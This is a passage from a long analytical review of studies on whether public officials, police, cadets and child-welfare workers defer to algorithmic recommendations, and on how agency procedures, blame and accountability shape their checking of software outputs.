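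The evidence on whether officers followed the advice is weaker than the evidence on whether they trusted it. The researchers do not compare how often officers followed advice that matched their intuition and advice that contradicted it. They report only that officers who trusted the advice more were more likely to follow it, and that result is borderline (p = 0.045). With each extra point of trust, the odds of following the advice were a little over a quarter higher. Trust was about 0.4 of a point lower when advice contradicted intuition, which at that rate would lower the odds by only about a tenth. The true effect of a contradiction may be much larger, since officers can reject advice without reporting in a survey that they distrust it.

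Some officers received no recommendation, but the researchers excluded them from the analysis because their responses could not be used to test the hypotheses. Without that group, it is unclear how many officers who followed matching advice would have gone to the same place anyway. The scenarios also had no right answer, so an officer who rejected the unexpected location may have corrected a faulty system or ignored a good prediction.

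### Cadets and members of the public given wrong advice

To measure how often people accept wrong advice, researchers need a task with a known answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave such a task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022, three years before the cadets.

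Kahn and colleagues based their main comparison on AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials (143 of 1,592) and the cadets in 3.9 per cent (20 of 516). These percentages seem to include trials where the advice was right and nobody could have made this error. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and knowledge and opinions of AI, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent.

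The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. In practice they got 77 per cent right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The statistical adjustment makes it less likely that skill explains the whole difference, but it relies on only five practice rounds per person.

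Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the cadets' training reduced automation bias but not algorithm aversion. The figures are hard to interpret, though, because it is unclear which trials they cover. They say that the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are about what one would expect for all the easier trials with AI advice. If the figures do cover all of those trials, the people counted as rejecting correct advice include many who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

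The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets more careful, but say they cannot prove it. Any of several differences could have contributed. Cadets are selected for the academy, all study in one country, and took part after three years in which AI had become far more familiar.

Participants did not change their answers significantly more often for an AI system than for a human analyst, which agrees with what the Dutch experiments found among citizens. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they read that testing was still under way. Members of the public responded almost identically to the two descriptions. The cadets' response was reasonable, but it means that a false assurance about testing might mislead them more than it would the public.

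### Child-welfare workers in interviews and at work

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 child-welfare practitioners in Britain and the United States about three tools that flag or score children at risk. Nine described combining the tool's output with their own judgment, which Snow calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common approach, and deference was rare. One practitioner said that a high score on a case she had meant to close would make her look at it again but wouldn't necessarily change her mind.

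The interviews give a better idea of how practitioners want to use these tools than of how they do use them. Five of the 13 were not yet using the tool, so they described what they expected to do. The others may not have noticed when they deferred to it, because a person who never opens a file doesn't learn what she missed. The practitioners' own judgment was also not always a reliable safeguard. Snow asked them about a boy whom the tool rated as low risk apart from poor school attendance, and told them their office had wrongly closed a similar case the week before. Several said they would be more cautious because of the earlier mistake. Snow considers this a bias, though she accepts that some may have been learning from experience.

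De-Arteaga and colleagues used a fault in a real system to study workers' actual decisions. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It gave each report a score from 1 to 20 and marked the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home as mandatory investigations. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to close these cases. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some inputs, often recording a zero where a family had a history. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen, using records of 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

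The workers took the tool into account but did not always follow it. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases that carried the label and 57 per cent of those that carried it by mistake. They closed the other 43 per cent of the wrongly labelled cases, even though each closure required a supervisor's approval.

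The remaining 57 per cent are not necessarily deference, because workers could have had good reasons to investigate cases that had just missed the threshold. The researchers also cannot say how many of these cases workers would have investigated without the label, because they could not reproduce the fault for the period before the tool. However, the wrongly labelled cases had lower predicted risk than cases that qualified for the label, and workers without the tool had investigated only 58 per cent of the qualifying cases. The label may therefore have led to some unnecessary investigations.

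Workers were particularly good at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the others. The agency opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations of underrated cases, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigations. The workers had evidently found something in the call or the family's records that the score did not reflect. An official who relied on the software to flag these underrated cases would have made omission errors.

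Hotline workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overrated cases about as often as correctly scored cases that showed the same score. If they had recognised the inflated scores, they should have investigated these families less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. One possible reason is that hotline workers fear missing an abused child more than they fear an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite pattern among Maryland judges, who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but often followed ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

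The county's workers had several advantages. They could still see the correct records and had learned to read them before the tool existed, and most of the errors in the scores were small. Unlike in Kentucky, there was no sign that race affected how workers responded to the tool. Investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children.

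Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of workers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of removal from home within two years. These teams were supposed to discuss the family's history and the new report and reach a view before looking at the score.

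The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered whether the child's cuts could have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to pass on new allegations of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already dealing with the family. Otherwise, teams explained away scores that conflicted with their decisions. They said that the tool relied too much on old records or did not account for the present situation, and they were sometimes right, because it did not use the new report at all. Teams found scores in the middle of the range useless, but the researchers never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision.

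This last habit resembles what Selten and colleagues found among police officers. It would not cause automation bias in these meetings, since the workers had already examined the evidence when they saw the score. But it could still leave them overconfident, because a team that has misread a family's situation may take a matching score as confirmation.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant relationship between scores and decisions, but they had too few reports to rule out a moderate one. The workers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. The researchers did not establish which scores were wrong, so the transcripts show that the score had little influence but not whether it should have had more.

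### Why the results differ

The table shows how differently these researchers set up their comparisons.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Could they identify wrong outputs? | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | The same score from an algorithm and from consultants | No | Choices in a survey |
| Selten and colleagues | Advice that matched or contradicted intuition | No | Trust and choices in a survey |
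| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and the public, before and after advice | Yes | Answers to a timed task |
| Snow | Practitioners' accounts of their own use | No | Interviews |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Displayed scores and recalculated scores | Yes, by the model's own standard | Logged decisions |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Decisions before and after seeing a score | No | Conversations at work |

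Whether a study finds automation bias can depend on whether it compares software with human advice or with no advice. Suppose that 20 of 100 officials would wrongly stop a claim without advice, 40 would do so on the advice of software, and 40 on the advice of a colleague. A researcher comparing the two advisers would report no automation bias, while one comparing software with no advice would find 20 extra errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc prefer the comparison with a human adviser because they want to know what is special about algorithms. The 20 extra errors matter more to an agency deciding whether to install a tool, and it makes little difference to claimants that a colleague's advice could have caused them too.

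The evidence against an output was also easy to find in most of these studies. The Dutch participants had it in the same table as the score, and the cadets had a guide to the aircraft. The Douglas County teams had gone through the family's history before they saw a number. The Allegheny workers were most like a caseworker who hasn't opened the file, because they had to search a large database, but they had also just taken the call. When an official sees the flag first and the file only if she asks for it, inattention and lack of effort have more opportunity to cause errors.

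Time matters for the same reason. Survey participants could take as long as they liked to consider three teachers, and the Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. Neither situation is much like that of a benefits officer who must clear a queue of flags alone by the end of the day. The cadets did work under time pressure, but only for ten trials, not a whole working day.

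Officials may appear more independent in surveys and interviews than they are, because most people want to seem careful and their answers have no consequences. Records of actual decisions avoid this problem but seldom show why an official made a decision. An Allegheny worker who closed a wrongly labelled case may have noticed the error, or she may have closed it because of something in the call unrelated to the score.

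The kind of output may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the truth, while research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions about the future. A child-welfare score is a prediction, and workers can easily tell themselves that they know the family better. A payroll match is a claim about a present fact, which seems more like something a computer could get right. Officials who dispute a risk score might therefore accept a match without argument, but none of these studies tested matches.

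### How common deference is among officials

No one has measured how often officials in general defer to software. Most of these studies recorded whether people followed an output, but an official can follow an output after checking it carefully. Only the Douglas County transcripts show much of what officials examined before deciding, and the procedure there required them to form a view before they saw the score.

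Most officials seem willing to override a computer when they can see contrary evidence or know the case well, which counts against the idea that they always accept its output. Around 95 per cent of the Dutch civil servants declined to follow the algorithm's score, and the Allegheny workers closed more than two in five of the cases that the tool had wrongly marked for investigation.

Errors of deference may still be common enough to matter. The cadets followed about one in twelve wrong recommendations under fairly favourable conditions, with the means of checking in front of them. At that rate, officials in a large agency who received 6,000 wrong flags a year would make about 500 bad decisions. The rate could be much higher where officials see the flag before forming their own view and the file takes effort to open, but researchers have not yet measured it among officials in those conditions.

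## How agencies make agreement easier than disagreement

An official can distrust her software and still follow nearly all of its recommendations, because her agency has made disagreeing harder than agreeing. Suppose the caseworker opens the housing benefit file, sees that the dates of birth differ and concludes that the payroll match is wrong. She can stop the payment with one click, but to keep it going she may have to write a justification, answer a supervisor's questions about it, and explain at the end of the week why she closed fewer claims than her colleagues.

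### One flag from the caseworker's side

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate her choice when the file contradicts a flag. It measures every downside, including the blame she expects, in minutes of her time. She would give up 300 minutes to avoid a formal reprimand. She estimates the chance of a reprimand at 1 in 300 if she accepts the flag without opening the file, 1 in 100 if the log shows that she opened the file and accepted the flag anyway, and 1 in 20 if she overrides the flag.

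| Cost to her in minutes (illustrative) | Accepts without opening the file | Opens the file and accepts anyway | Opens the file and overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the file | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Writing a justification | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Answering the supervisor | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Expected blame | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 1 | 5 | 35 |

The table omits the claimant's rent money because he bears that loss himself. A conscientious caseworker will take it into account. Once she has read the file, she will override the flag if sparing him that loss matters more to her than 30 minutes of her time, as it would to many people. But she has to decide whether to open the file before she knows what is in it. If seven files in every hundred contradict the flag, opening all hundred takes 200 minutes and the seven overrides take another 231. Preventing each error then takes her about an hour, roughly twice as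 long as it would if overriding took no time.

The middle column shows another reason for her not to open the file. If she sees the evidence and accepts the flag anyway, she is worse off than if she had never looked. An agency can thereby teach its staff not to look, and a manager who found the unopened files would probably blame laziness or too much faith in the computer.

Output targets add to the pressure to agree. Suppose an official must close 60 flagged claims in a seven-hour day, and each needs five minutes of routine work. Reading every file brings that to seven minutes, which fills the day and leaves no time for overrides. If she overrides the seven per cent of flags that deserve it, and each override takes another 18 minutes, she will close about 51 claims. Her managers may sincerely want her to catch errors, but she cannot correct the ones she finds and still meet the target.

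A benefits official risks more blame for wrongly overriding a flag than for wrongly accepting one, because the two mistakes are discovered differently. If she overrides a flag and the claimant did hide his wages, an auditor will find her name beside the money the agency lost. If she accepts a flag based on a bad match, the claimant complains to another team, which corrects the record and probably attributes the mistake to the data. In child protection, fear of blame may instead encourage workers to override low risk scores, as hotline workers in Allegheny County often did.

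One extra step does not force officials to agree with the software. The Allegheny workers closed many wrongly marked reports even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval. Agencies also have decent reasons for such steps. Requiring a written justification may discourage an official from overriding the software out of prejudice, and the people who maintain the software can use the justifications to find where its rules go wrong. The problem arises when an agency requires reasons only from officials who disagree with the software.

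### The Home Office's tool for choosing immigration cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) in immigration enforcement. Privacy International, a campaign group that examined training materials for the tool, argues that its design pushes officials towards accepting its recommendations. Officials have to explain their decision when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one.

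The *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's own account of IPIC, given to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for data protection and freedom of information. IPIC applies "business rules" that include or exclude records according to set conditions. Managers can narrow the pool to suit their priorities, and the tool returns a ranked list of cases with a recommended next action for staff to accept or reject. The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject any action they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, because staff must still enter it in the main casework system.

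Privacy International could be right even if all of this is true. An office with no target for acceptances may have one for the number of cases handled, and a caseworker who is encouraged to reject recommendations must still write the same explanation when she does. The further step after acceptance weakens the campaigners' argument a little. If entering an action takes ten minutes and explaining a rejection takes one, rejecting is quicker. But a caseworker who rejects a recommendation has no action to show for her time and must go on to the next case. Whether rejecting suits her better then depends on whether her managers count recommendations reviewed or actions completed.

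Neither account shows how caseworkers behave. The Home Office checks its data and business rules every year by drawing random samples, which could reveal a faulty rule. It would also have to examine caseworkers' decisions to find out whether they notice when a rule has produced a bad recommendation.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. Privacy International reports that the training materials mention recommendations on deportations, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives EU citizens a right to stay in the UK after Brexit. The Home Office replies that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, never whether to grant or refuse an application or bail. The Commissioner accepted this, but he was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold parts of its documents and did not test the tool. Computer Weekly reported in August 2025 that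 Privacy International had filed a 94-page complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool.

If the Home Office is right, accepting a bad recommendation does less harm because someone must still decide the case. But the Home Office also defended keeping the criteria secret by arguing that people who knew them could get their cases treated as extremely low priority and so escape enforcement. That would work only if caseworkers seldom looked at cases that IPIC ranked low. A case that the rules wrongly put at the bottom of the list might therefore wait indefinitely, with no recommendation for a caseworker to reject. This would be an omission error, which making rejections easier would not prevent.

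The Home Office developed IPIC's rules itself, so trust in an outside vendor cannot explain why its staff agree with them. Even with bought software, caseworkers who accept flags because rejecting them takes longer will keep accepting them after a court rules against the vendor, unless the agency also changes its procedures.

### Border officers who could not correct a watchlist

The Home Office made disagreement harder still at the border, apparently without meaning to. On 2 October 2024 it introduced Helios, a system for checking travellers against watchlists. Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* describes Helios as a collaboration between the UK Border Force and the defence company BAE Systems that lets officers search watchlists held in separately maintained systems.

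A dedicated team had corrected errors in real time under the previous system, but under Helios only the owner of the original record could correct it, and officers had no dedicated way of telling the owner about a mistake. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* reports that the Home Office told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. The Home Office later acknowledged that other staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how. The ICO concluded that inaccurate information had led to people being wrongly detained for additional checks.

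On 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch, the Home Office gave officers a temporary online form for reporting problems. By March 2026 they had reported more than 6,500, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. If each removal came from a separate report, officers were right at least three times in four. They could recognise bad records, but before the form they lacked a way to get them corrected.

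The numbers do not measure how many bad records officers missed. Officers may have known about some of the errors for months before reporting them, so the form may not have made anyone more observant. But 5,000 removals in about five months is good evidence that staff will challenge a computer record when they have a workable way to do it.

An officer who detained a traveller on a record she knew to be wrong was not showing automation bias, because she had compared the record with other information and reached the right conclusion but had no way to act on it. The system's logs would probably still record her as agreeing with the watchlist. After several reports had brought no result, she might also have stopped asking whether records were right, and the agency would then have made her deferential.

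### Blame for a system one barely controls

The caseworker in the table expects less blame for accepting a wrong flag than for a mistaken override. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gives a reason to doubt that this protection lasts. In a 2019 article, she coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though she had little control over it. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and in Elish's account the operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame although a light on the control panel had led them to think an open valve was shut.

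Both accounts can be true of the same office. An agency may treat one wrongly stopped payment as a data problem, then conclude after a suicide or a newspaper investigation that its caseworkers should have opened the files. An official who foresees this has reason to fear blame whichever way she decides, but the paperwork for an override still favours agreement. If the expected blame for accepting the flag unread rises from the equivalent of 1 minute of work to 15, it matches the expected blame for an override, but the override also requires 20 minutes of paperwork, for a total of 35.

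Police officers can be in a similar position when they use facial recognition. *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) describes the arrest of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom a facial recognition program had linked to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, but spent five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The program's manufacturer said that trained professionals had to corroborate its results independently, which made checking the job of the police. The police admitted to "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI tools.

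Vagle, a law professor, links such cases to cognitive surrender, in which people give up their own judgment to a machine, and to agnotology, the study of how ignorance arises and persists. He argues that the police accept a program's quick answer instead of doing laborious and expensive investigation. Agreeing with the program is easier because checking an alibi several states away takes far more effort than reading a name on a screen.

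The essay provides limited evidence about deference. Vagle acknowledges that it is unclear how much detectives did to corroborate the match between the search and the warrant. They may have checked nothing, or they may have looked at other evidence and misjudged it, and an agency would need to respond differently in each case. His other examples come mostly from press reports of wrongful arrests. An officer who discards a bad match does not make the news, so these reports cannot show how often the police defer. The Lipps case does establish that a facial recognition result can lead to months in jail even when easily available evidence contradicts it.

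### Hearings that begin from the computer's answer

Benefit claimants who lose their payments can usually appeal to someone who has more time than a caseworker with a queue. Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argued that this safeguard is weaker than it appears because hearing officers tend to presume that computer systems are infallible. An expert could explain how the system reached its answer and where it might have gone wrong, but Citron thought American law would usually deny claimants an expert because of the expense.

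Citron's reasoning concerns *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedures a person is due. A court weighs what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what the safeguard would cost the government. She objects that working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over the many decisions that fixing the system would correct.

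Suppose an expert charges $20,000 to find a fault that has cost 500 claimants $2,400 each. That fee is small compared with their combined loss of $1.2 million. But each hearing concerns a single claimant, and nobody would spend $20,000 to recover $2,400. All 500 hearings could therefore go ahead without the expert, leaving the fault undetected.

Citron makes a legal argument and did not measure how often hearing officers side with a computer. Her claim about their beliefs also fits poorly with later evidence, such as the Dutch experiments in which civil servants followed an algorithm less often than they followed consultants. Much of her argument holds without that claim. She reports that the benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step of a decision. Programmers also routinely changed the substance of rules when they turned them into code.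 Even a hearing officer with no special faith in computers could not find such a mistake without a record to inspect or an expert to question. The officer would have only the claimant's word against an official printout, and it would be easier to uphold the decision.

Agencies often buy software to save money on staff, which can leave officials too little time to check its output. Citron notes that Texas expected automation to let it cut 60 per cent of its eligibility workers within two years. Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 per cent after automating public benefits, while its eligibility workers remained responsible for finalising the system's recommendations. If the number of claims stays the same, a 43 per cent cut leaves each remaining employee with about 75 per cent more claims. The software does some of the work, but if an agency cuts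 staff by the full amount of labour it saves, no one is left to look for the software's errors.

### The human reviewer as a defence of the tool

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argues that human review can make matters worse. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. He objects that people are mostly unable to carry out the oversight expected of them, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools. An agency that could not defend a tool on its accuracy can point to the official who makes the final decision, and responsibility for the tool's faults shifts to that official.

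The Home Office has defended IPIC by telling the person who requested its documents that the final decision "always rests with the caseworker". UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* relays a Guardian report on the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, which listed IPIC among several tools used in migration cases. The Home Office responded that AI does not replace human decisions. These are good answers if caseworkers examine each recommendation properly, but they give a false impression of safety if caseworkers mostly accept recommendations without checking them. The Home Office would need to know which is happening before relying on these answers.

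Officials catch errors when they have the time, information and authority, which is the best reply to Green. The Allegheny workers had all three when they spotted children whose risk the tool had underrated, and the border officers got thousands of bad records removed once they had a form to fill in. A rule removing people from these decisions would have prevented those corrections.

Green can accept all of this. He argues that agencies assume their staff will catch errors without finding out whether they do, and that agencies should have to produce evidence before they use the tool. The remaining disagreement is over who has the burden of proof. The successes in Allegheny County give us reason to think that review can work, but not much reason to trust it in an office where each caseworker has thirty seconds per claim. It seems fair to ask an agency for evidence about its own staff, especially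 as it already holds the files and the logs.

### What an agreement rate can and cannot show

Agreement rates are the figures most readily available to agencies. Spanish police use VioGén, an Interior Ministry system that estimates the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The Eticas Foundation reported in 2022, after an external audit, that officers kept the computed risk level in about 95 per cent of cases. There are three reasons to be cautious about citing this figure as evidence of automation bias, as people often do. The first is that the scores may have been right. The second is that officers fill in the questionnaire from which VioGén computes the level, so when they agree with it they are partly agreeing with their own answers. The third is that the system lets officers raise the level but not lower it, so an officer who thinks a score is too high will appear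 to accept it.

An agreement rate is more useful when the agency also knows how often the software is wrong. Suppose an audit of a random sample finds that 10 per cent of flags were wrong, while officials overrode only 1 per cent. Even if every override was correct, officials accepted a wrong flag in at least 9 per cent of cases. The share of all cases in which officials accept a wrong output is at least the software's error rate minus their override rate. With an override rate of 5 per cent, as in Spain, the same error rate would mean that officials accepted a wrong output in at least 5 per cent of cases.

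This minimum shows that errors got through, but some may have been impossible to catch. To identify automation bias, the agency has to know whether the file held contrary evidence, which the audit can show, and whether the official opened it, which the logs can show. The logs cannot show whether she read it. The agency should also audit some claims that the software did not flag, because an agreement rate based on flags leaves out omission errors.

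Next, the agency needs to know what officials would have decided without the software. It could hide the flag on a random sample of claims until the caseworker has recorded a first decision. It could also give staff closed claims with known answers and attach wrong flags to some, which would put no claimant at risk.

Even these tests would not show whether officials had believed the wrong flags or had found them too much trouble to reject. To find out, the agency could stop requiring a written justification for rejecting a flag in half its offices, chosen at random, and keep the software the same. If officials in those offices then rejected more wrong flags but no more right ones, they had probably been recognising errors and letting them through. If they rejected more of both in equal proportion, the easier process had made them more willing to disagree but no better at choosing when. If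 nothing changed, the justification had not been what held them back, and the agency should look at its targets, the blame its staff expect, and whether they open the files at all.

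## What makes an official check the output

An agency that wants its officials to check more can tell them that they will have to answer for their decisions. This takes little effort and should help, since an official who expects questions about a stopped payment has a reason to check the file before stopping it. Experiments give this idea some support, but the effect depends heavily on what people have to answer for and to whom.

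*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which means being prepared to explain one's actions to someone else. The caseworker is responsible for her claims even if nobody ever asks about them, but she is accountable only if somebody might ask her to explain what she did.

### Students and pilots who had to answer for their work

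In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) held some students in a flight simulation accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both forms of accountability reduced automation bias. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors partly to a belief that the aid had better judgment. Accountability seems better suited to preventing the lapses than to correcting the belief, because a caseworker who sincerely thinks the payroll match is more reliable than her own judgment can explain without embarrassment why she followed it.

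A later experiment suggests that accountability matters more when the software is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Perhaps the accountable students noticed when the aid was poor and checked it more.

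Students in a laboratory may have unusually little reason to check, so accountability may do more for them than for officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These workers had no stake in the answers and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice carefully. But experts also know more about the task than online workers do, which could explain the difference just as well.

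*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes two experiments run side by side, one with students and one with commercial pilots flying simulated flights. Imposing accountability had no significant effect on the pilots' performance, unlike the students'. But when the researchers reexamined the data, they found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation had checked it more often and made fewer errors.

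This second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could choose which pilots to hold accountable but not which pilots would feel accountable. Naturally careful people may both feel accountable and check their instruments. Checking could also lead pilots to see themselves as accountable. The pilots' accounts of their own thinking weren't always reliable either. When they explained their decisions, they tended to remember cues that had not been there.

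Making pilots accountable to the experimenter showed no effect, perhaps because they already answer to their airline and the aviation authorities. An official who answers to a manager, an auditor and an appeals tribunal is in much the same position, so another reminder that she is accountable may also add little.

The 1996 account compares students who felt accountable with students who did not, the same comparison that produced the correlation among the pilots. If these were the students in the 2000 paper, which reports that people made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable, that effect may be less certain than the later paper suggests.

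Wilkins found nearly the reverse of the pilots' result. He had 40 people play a simulation with an automated partner and told half of them that an interview would follow. Expecting an interview affected how many resources people shared and what they scored, even with no authority figure in the room, but those who expected it did not rate themselves as significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. The experiment was small, only three of its eleven measures showed an effect, and sharing resources is not the same as checking an output. Still, it suggests that people's answers to a questionnaire about accountability may not accurately reflect how accountability affects them.

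### A warning about errors and a reminder of responsibility

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, compared two short instructions that an agency could readily give its staff. They asked 93 people, nearly all students, to imagine they worked in human resources. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages on each applicant's background.

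All participants received basic instructions about the dashboard. One group also read that the dashboard used artificial intelligence, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all the relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision, and that participants therefore had to verify the ratings and were responsible for the choice. The researchers also told this group to expect questions about their reasoning.

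| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed background pages visited, first job | 8.32 | 15.18 | 10.47 |
| Detailed background pages visited, second job | 8.43 | 14.76 | 9.91 |
| Seconds spent on interview transcripts, second job | 15.22 | 32.22 | 17.77 |
| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
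| Suitable applicants chosen out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking. In the first task, the warned group visited significantly more of the detailed pages than the group with basic instructions. In the second, they spent more time on transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on any measure of checking, though people who received it were more likely to say they had checked because they felt responsible.

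With about 31 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the reminder works as well as the warning. In the first task, people with the reminder visited about two more detailed pages than the group with basic instructions, but the margin of error ran from four fewer to eight more, so the true effect could be as large as the seven extra pages that the warning produced.

Neither instruction led to better choices. There was little room for improvement, because people with only the basic instructions already chose, on average, more than four of the five suitable applicants. In the second task, people also directed their extra checking at the transcripts, which contained none of the planted errors. Kupfer and colleagues found that people who visited more of the background pages chose better applicants (correlations of 0.34 to 0.49), though conscientious people may simply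 do both. An official who gets only a general warning knows to look harder but not where. If she knew that the payroll match relies on names and towns, she could check the date of birth first.

The warned group also rated their own decisions higher than the basic group rated theirs (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5), although the decisions were no better. Two of the four questions in this rating asked whether people had considered and checked the information, so the higher score partly reflects the checking itself. Even so, extra clicks might make an official more confident in a decision without improving it.

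### Answering for the result and answering for the reasoning

An agency can hold a caseworker accountable for outcomes, by asking whether she stopped the right payments, or for her process, by asking how she decided which ones to stop. Kupfer and colleagues cite two experiments from the 1990s in which people performed better when they were held accountable for their process, but not when they were held accountable for the outcome. They offer this as one possible reason why their reminder failed.

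The explanation doesn't fit their own experiment very well. People were reminded that they were responsible for the decision, but they were also told to expect questions about their reasoning, which made them answer for their process. The students in the 2000 experiment had to answer for their performance or accuracy, which are outcomes, and they made fewer errors.

Whether a person can control the outcome may matter more. In Skitka's flight simulations the gauges were always right, so a student who checked them could nearly always get the right result. A benefits official who is held accountable for outcomes takes the blame even for errors that she couldn't have found by checking the file. She also gets credit for luck, since she could accept every output without checking it and still have a respectable record.

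Accountability for outcomes can even encourage deference. When an override carries more blame than a wrongly accepted flag, as it did for the caseworker in the earlier table, making her more afraid of blame gives her another reason to follow the software, because she can always say that she did what it recommended. Accountability for process makes this excuse less useful, provided that the agency asks about acceptances as well as overrides, because she must also explain what she looked at besides the flag.

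Questions about process work better under some conditions than others. Wilkins reports that Lerner and Tetlock, who reviewed research on accountability in 1999, found the greatest benefits when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves, and did not know their audience's views. An official who hears about the questions only after deciding can no longer check anything and can only think of a defence. If she knows that her manager wants to see fraud savings, she can work out which answer will please him without opening the file. Wilkins objects that people at work usually know exactly who will judge them.

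An agency could partly achieve this by drawing a random sample of decisions each week, with as many acceptances as overrides, and having someone from outside the team ask what evidence the official used. The reviewer should ask before anyone knows whether the decision was right. Wilkins also describes a 1983 experiment by Tetlock in which people held accountable for their judgments gave less weight to the first information they received. That effect would be valuable in an office where the flag appears first on the screen. But these findings come mostly from people judging other people, and nobody has shown that such questions make benefits officials check more. The questions could also lead officials to open every file briefly just so the log shows they opened it.

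### Training, prompts and a second person

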